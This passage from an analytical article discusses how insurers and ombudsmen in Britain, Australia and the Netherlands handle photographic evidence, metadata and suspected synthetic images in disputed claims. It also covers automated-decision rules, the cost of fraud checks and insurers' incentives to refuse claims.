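In Britain, the customer has to show, within reason, that an event covered by the policy happened and caused a loss. The insurer must then pay unless it can show that an exclusion or another term lets it refuse. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5861217* applied this in 2026 to Mr S, who claimed about £200 for food that spoiled when his freezer lost power. He first sent a shopping list and later a few photographs, whose dates did not fit the power cut. His insurer asked whether the photographs showed the spoiled food or its replacement, and he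 complained instead of answering. The ombudsman thought the question was reasonable and did not tell the insurer to pay.

An insurer needs more evidence to allege fraud than to investigate a claim. In a 2022 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, *DRN-3332271*, an insurer had accused Mr O of fraud because the metadata of two photographs of his stolen laptop dated them after the theft. He said he had taken them months earlier for a repair. The ombudsman noted that users can change metadata, that a phone with the wrong settings records the wrong date, and that downloading pictures from online storage sometimes changes their dates. The ombudsman decided that the two photographs justified further investigation but were too little evidence for a finding of fraud. The insurer had to remove its entries from fraud databases. It also had to pay £300 because a mortgage lender had turned down Mr O and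 his partner over the fraud marker.

A detector's flag is weaker evidence than the metadata in that case. In the earlier example with 2 percent fakes, slightly more than half of the flags were wrong, so a flag alone would not meet the ombudsman's "more likely than not" test.

Metadata can support a finding of fraud when other evidence backs it up. In an Australian case that Insurance News reported, a driver bought insurance that began at 9.15 a.m. and sent crash photographs stamped 9.38 and 9.40. The other driver's photographs were stamped 8.41 and 8.53. Both sets showed the same unrelated silver car in the background, so they were probably taken at about the same time. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), the country's financial ombudsman, concluded that it was more likely the claimant who had changed his metadata, since he had a motive. He had also first sent a screenshot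 and then a picture of a computer screen instead of the originals.

AFCA asks for "clear, cogent and persuasive" evidence of fraud, according to Insurance News' *AFCA rejects ‘inexact proof’ of fraud in crash dispute*. The case concerned a 1985 Holden with an agreed value of A$85,000, whose driver said another car hit him when he braked for a kangaroo. His insurer relied on a forensic consultant hired by the other driver's insurer, and on inconsistencies in the other driver's story. AFCA ordered the Holden's insurer to settle the claim, pay A$2,000 in compensation and delete any reference to fraud.

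A claim with strong red flags can still be genuine. Insurance News' *Ombudsman rejects ‘implausible’ fake crash allegation* describes a BMW insured for an agreed value of A$175,000, although its owner had paid A$33,700 for it. He claimed days before the policy was due to renew at a lower value, and the insurer's investigator thought the car had been stationary and switched off when the other vehicle hit it. But the Australian Financial Complaints Authority accepted that the accident was genuine. Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled in *Uitspraak 2026-0709* (2026) that an insurer had not proved fraud over a chalet fire and had to pay.

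Photographs can also help the customer. In a hail claim reported by Insurance News, the insurer's expert attributed some dents to earlier damage, but the owner's pictures suggested the car had been undamaged before the storm. AFCA told the insurer to pay his repair quote of A$12,338 plus 20 percent, because no compelling evidence contradicted him. If insurers could dismiss such pictures as possibly synthetic without evidence of fakery, he would have had much less to counter the expert's opinion.

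An insurer that can't prove fraud may still be able to withhold payment. Insurance News' *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding* reports that QBE failed to prove that a company had lied about a crash, but AFCA let the insurer pause the claim until the company supplied more information. A pause is sensible when the customer can supply what is missing. Someone who has lost the only photograph of a stolen ring may never be able to, and then a pause has the same effect as a refusal, though the customer at least avoids a fraud marker.

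### Delay and decisions made by software

In Britain, section 13A of the Insurance Act 2015 also requires insurers to pay valid claims within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate, and customers can seek damages for late payment. An insurer with reasonable grounds to dispute a claim may withhold payment during the dispute, though it can still be liable for handling the dispute badly. It is an open question whether a detector's flag counts as reasonable grounds. Browne Jacobson's *Climate, technology and the protection gap* discusses section 13A through a 2025 dispute over a care home's lost business, in which the High Court gave the insurer summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial.

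Consumers have the cheaper option of going to an ombudsman, who considers whether the insurer's checks were proportionate to the claim. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5957962* (2025), the ombudsman considered the scrutiny of Mr M's account proportionate to the value of his claim and the concerns about it. An insurer would find it harder to defend months of questions about a €200 claim based only on a flag.

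Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects, as refusing a large claim probably would. Where such decisions are allowed because a contract requires them or the customer has agreed, the customer can contest the result and ask for a person to step in. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept these safeguards.

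Having a person nominally review each decision may not satisfy the rule on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. By the same reasoning, an insurer could be breaking the rule if its handlers refuse every claim that a detector flags. *Can AI-driven claims decisions withstand scrutiny?* (Madders, 2026) raises the broader legal question as insurers try to settle claims faster and cut costs. Insurers can avoid most of these problems by using software only to approve claims, provided that people make the refusals and consider more than the flag.

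### Who pays for fraud and for the checks

Insurers can try to recover their costs from fraudsters they catch. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5672565*, Mr D did not explain inconsistencies in his accommodation invoices, and the ombudsman allowed his insurer to try to recover the costs of the claim from him. Recovery is unlikely if the fraudster has no money or used a stolen identity.

The remaining cost falls mostly on other policyholders. Araullo reports in *Can you spot the fake?* that fraud adds an average of £50 a year to a British customer's premiums. After audits, the European insurer still lost about €30 million, made up of €17 million in false claims it paid and €13 million spent on auditing. If one customer in five made a claim, as Müller and colleagues assume, the insurer had 2.5 million policies and the loss came to €12 per policy.

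The burden is much larger for each honest claimant who comes under suspicion. The same insurer would investigate about 19,000 of them, and some would wait weeks for money to replace a car. Paying €100 to each honest claimant it investigated would add about 76 cents to the average premium and give the insurer a reason to prefer checks that bother fewer honest people. I know of no insurer that does this.

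Honest claimants may also receive smaller settlements. The theory of underpayment predicts that insurers will pay less than full value for losses that are easy to fake, such as a stained sofa.

### Whether AI gives insurers an excuse to refuse

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the customer contests the refusal. It can easily say that a picture may be synthetic, which is hard for the customer to disprove. This incentive also appears in the model by Müller and colleagues. When audits are cheap, the insurer in the model makes more profit with some fraud than with none, because it pays nothing at all when it catches someone exaggerating a real loss.

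The formula for the cheat's calculation also applies to an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim. The insurer keeps the payment if the customer gives up, and pays compensation on top of the claim if the customer wins. In the Holden case, it stood to save A$85,000 and had to pay A$2,000 in compensation. On those sums alone, wrongful refusal would be profitable unless about 98 percent of such customers complained and won. This calculation leaves out legal costs, staff time and lost business, and it does not mean that the insurer acted in bad faith.

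Many customers may never complain, and some may not know that they have a fraud marker. Mr O and his wife discovered theirs only when a lender refused them a mortgage. Verbond van Verzekeraars (2025), the Dutch insurers' association, reports that its members made 3,567 entries in a shared fraud register in 2024. Kifid decided 12 complaints that year about fraud and entries in the register, and four led to removal. The small number of complaints could also mean that nearly all of the entries were justified.

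Insurers can reply that treating customers badly is expensive. Müller and colleagues note that honest customers may leave after an investigation, which affects the insurer's choices in the same way as more expensive audits. Boccard and Legros add that sales staff push for lighter checks than claims staff do. In their model, however, competition lowers premiums and payments, and smaller payments make audits less worthwhile, so fraud rises. They find that insurers gain from a joint audit agency only when competition is moderate.

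The reply is most convincing for car insurance. The FCA reports that British motor insurers accepted 99 percent of claims in 2025 and paid out 59 percent of premiums, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Car insurers evidently do not refuse claims on a large scale, although the acceptance rate does not show whether they underpay. Home insurers accepted only 62 to 71 percent of claims, and customers complained about 7 to 13 percent. The FCA warns that companies count accepted home claims inconsistently, so the gap between car and home insurance may be smaller than it looks.

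Home insurance customers rarely claim, so most choose an insurer without knowing how it treats people after a loss. The FCA publishes figures for individual companies but says it does not intend them to help consumers choose products directly. It uses them to decide which companies to supervise more closely. For example, insurers agreed to pause sales of GAP insurance, which covers the difference between a car's value and what its owner paid or owes, after the data helped show that it was poor value. In 2022, insurers had paid out only 7 percent of GAP premiums in claims.

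The published measures do not separate refusals for suspected fraud from other refusals. If insurers began refusing honest customers' claims because they suspected the pictures were synthetic, the regulator might see a lower acceptance rate and more complaints, but it could not tell the cause from these figures. Insurers could report how many claims they refuse over suspected synthetic media, and how many of those refusals an ombudsman later overturns.
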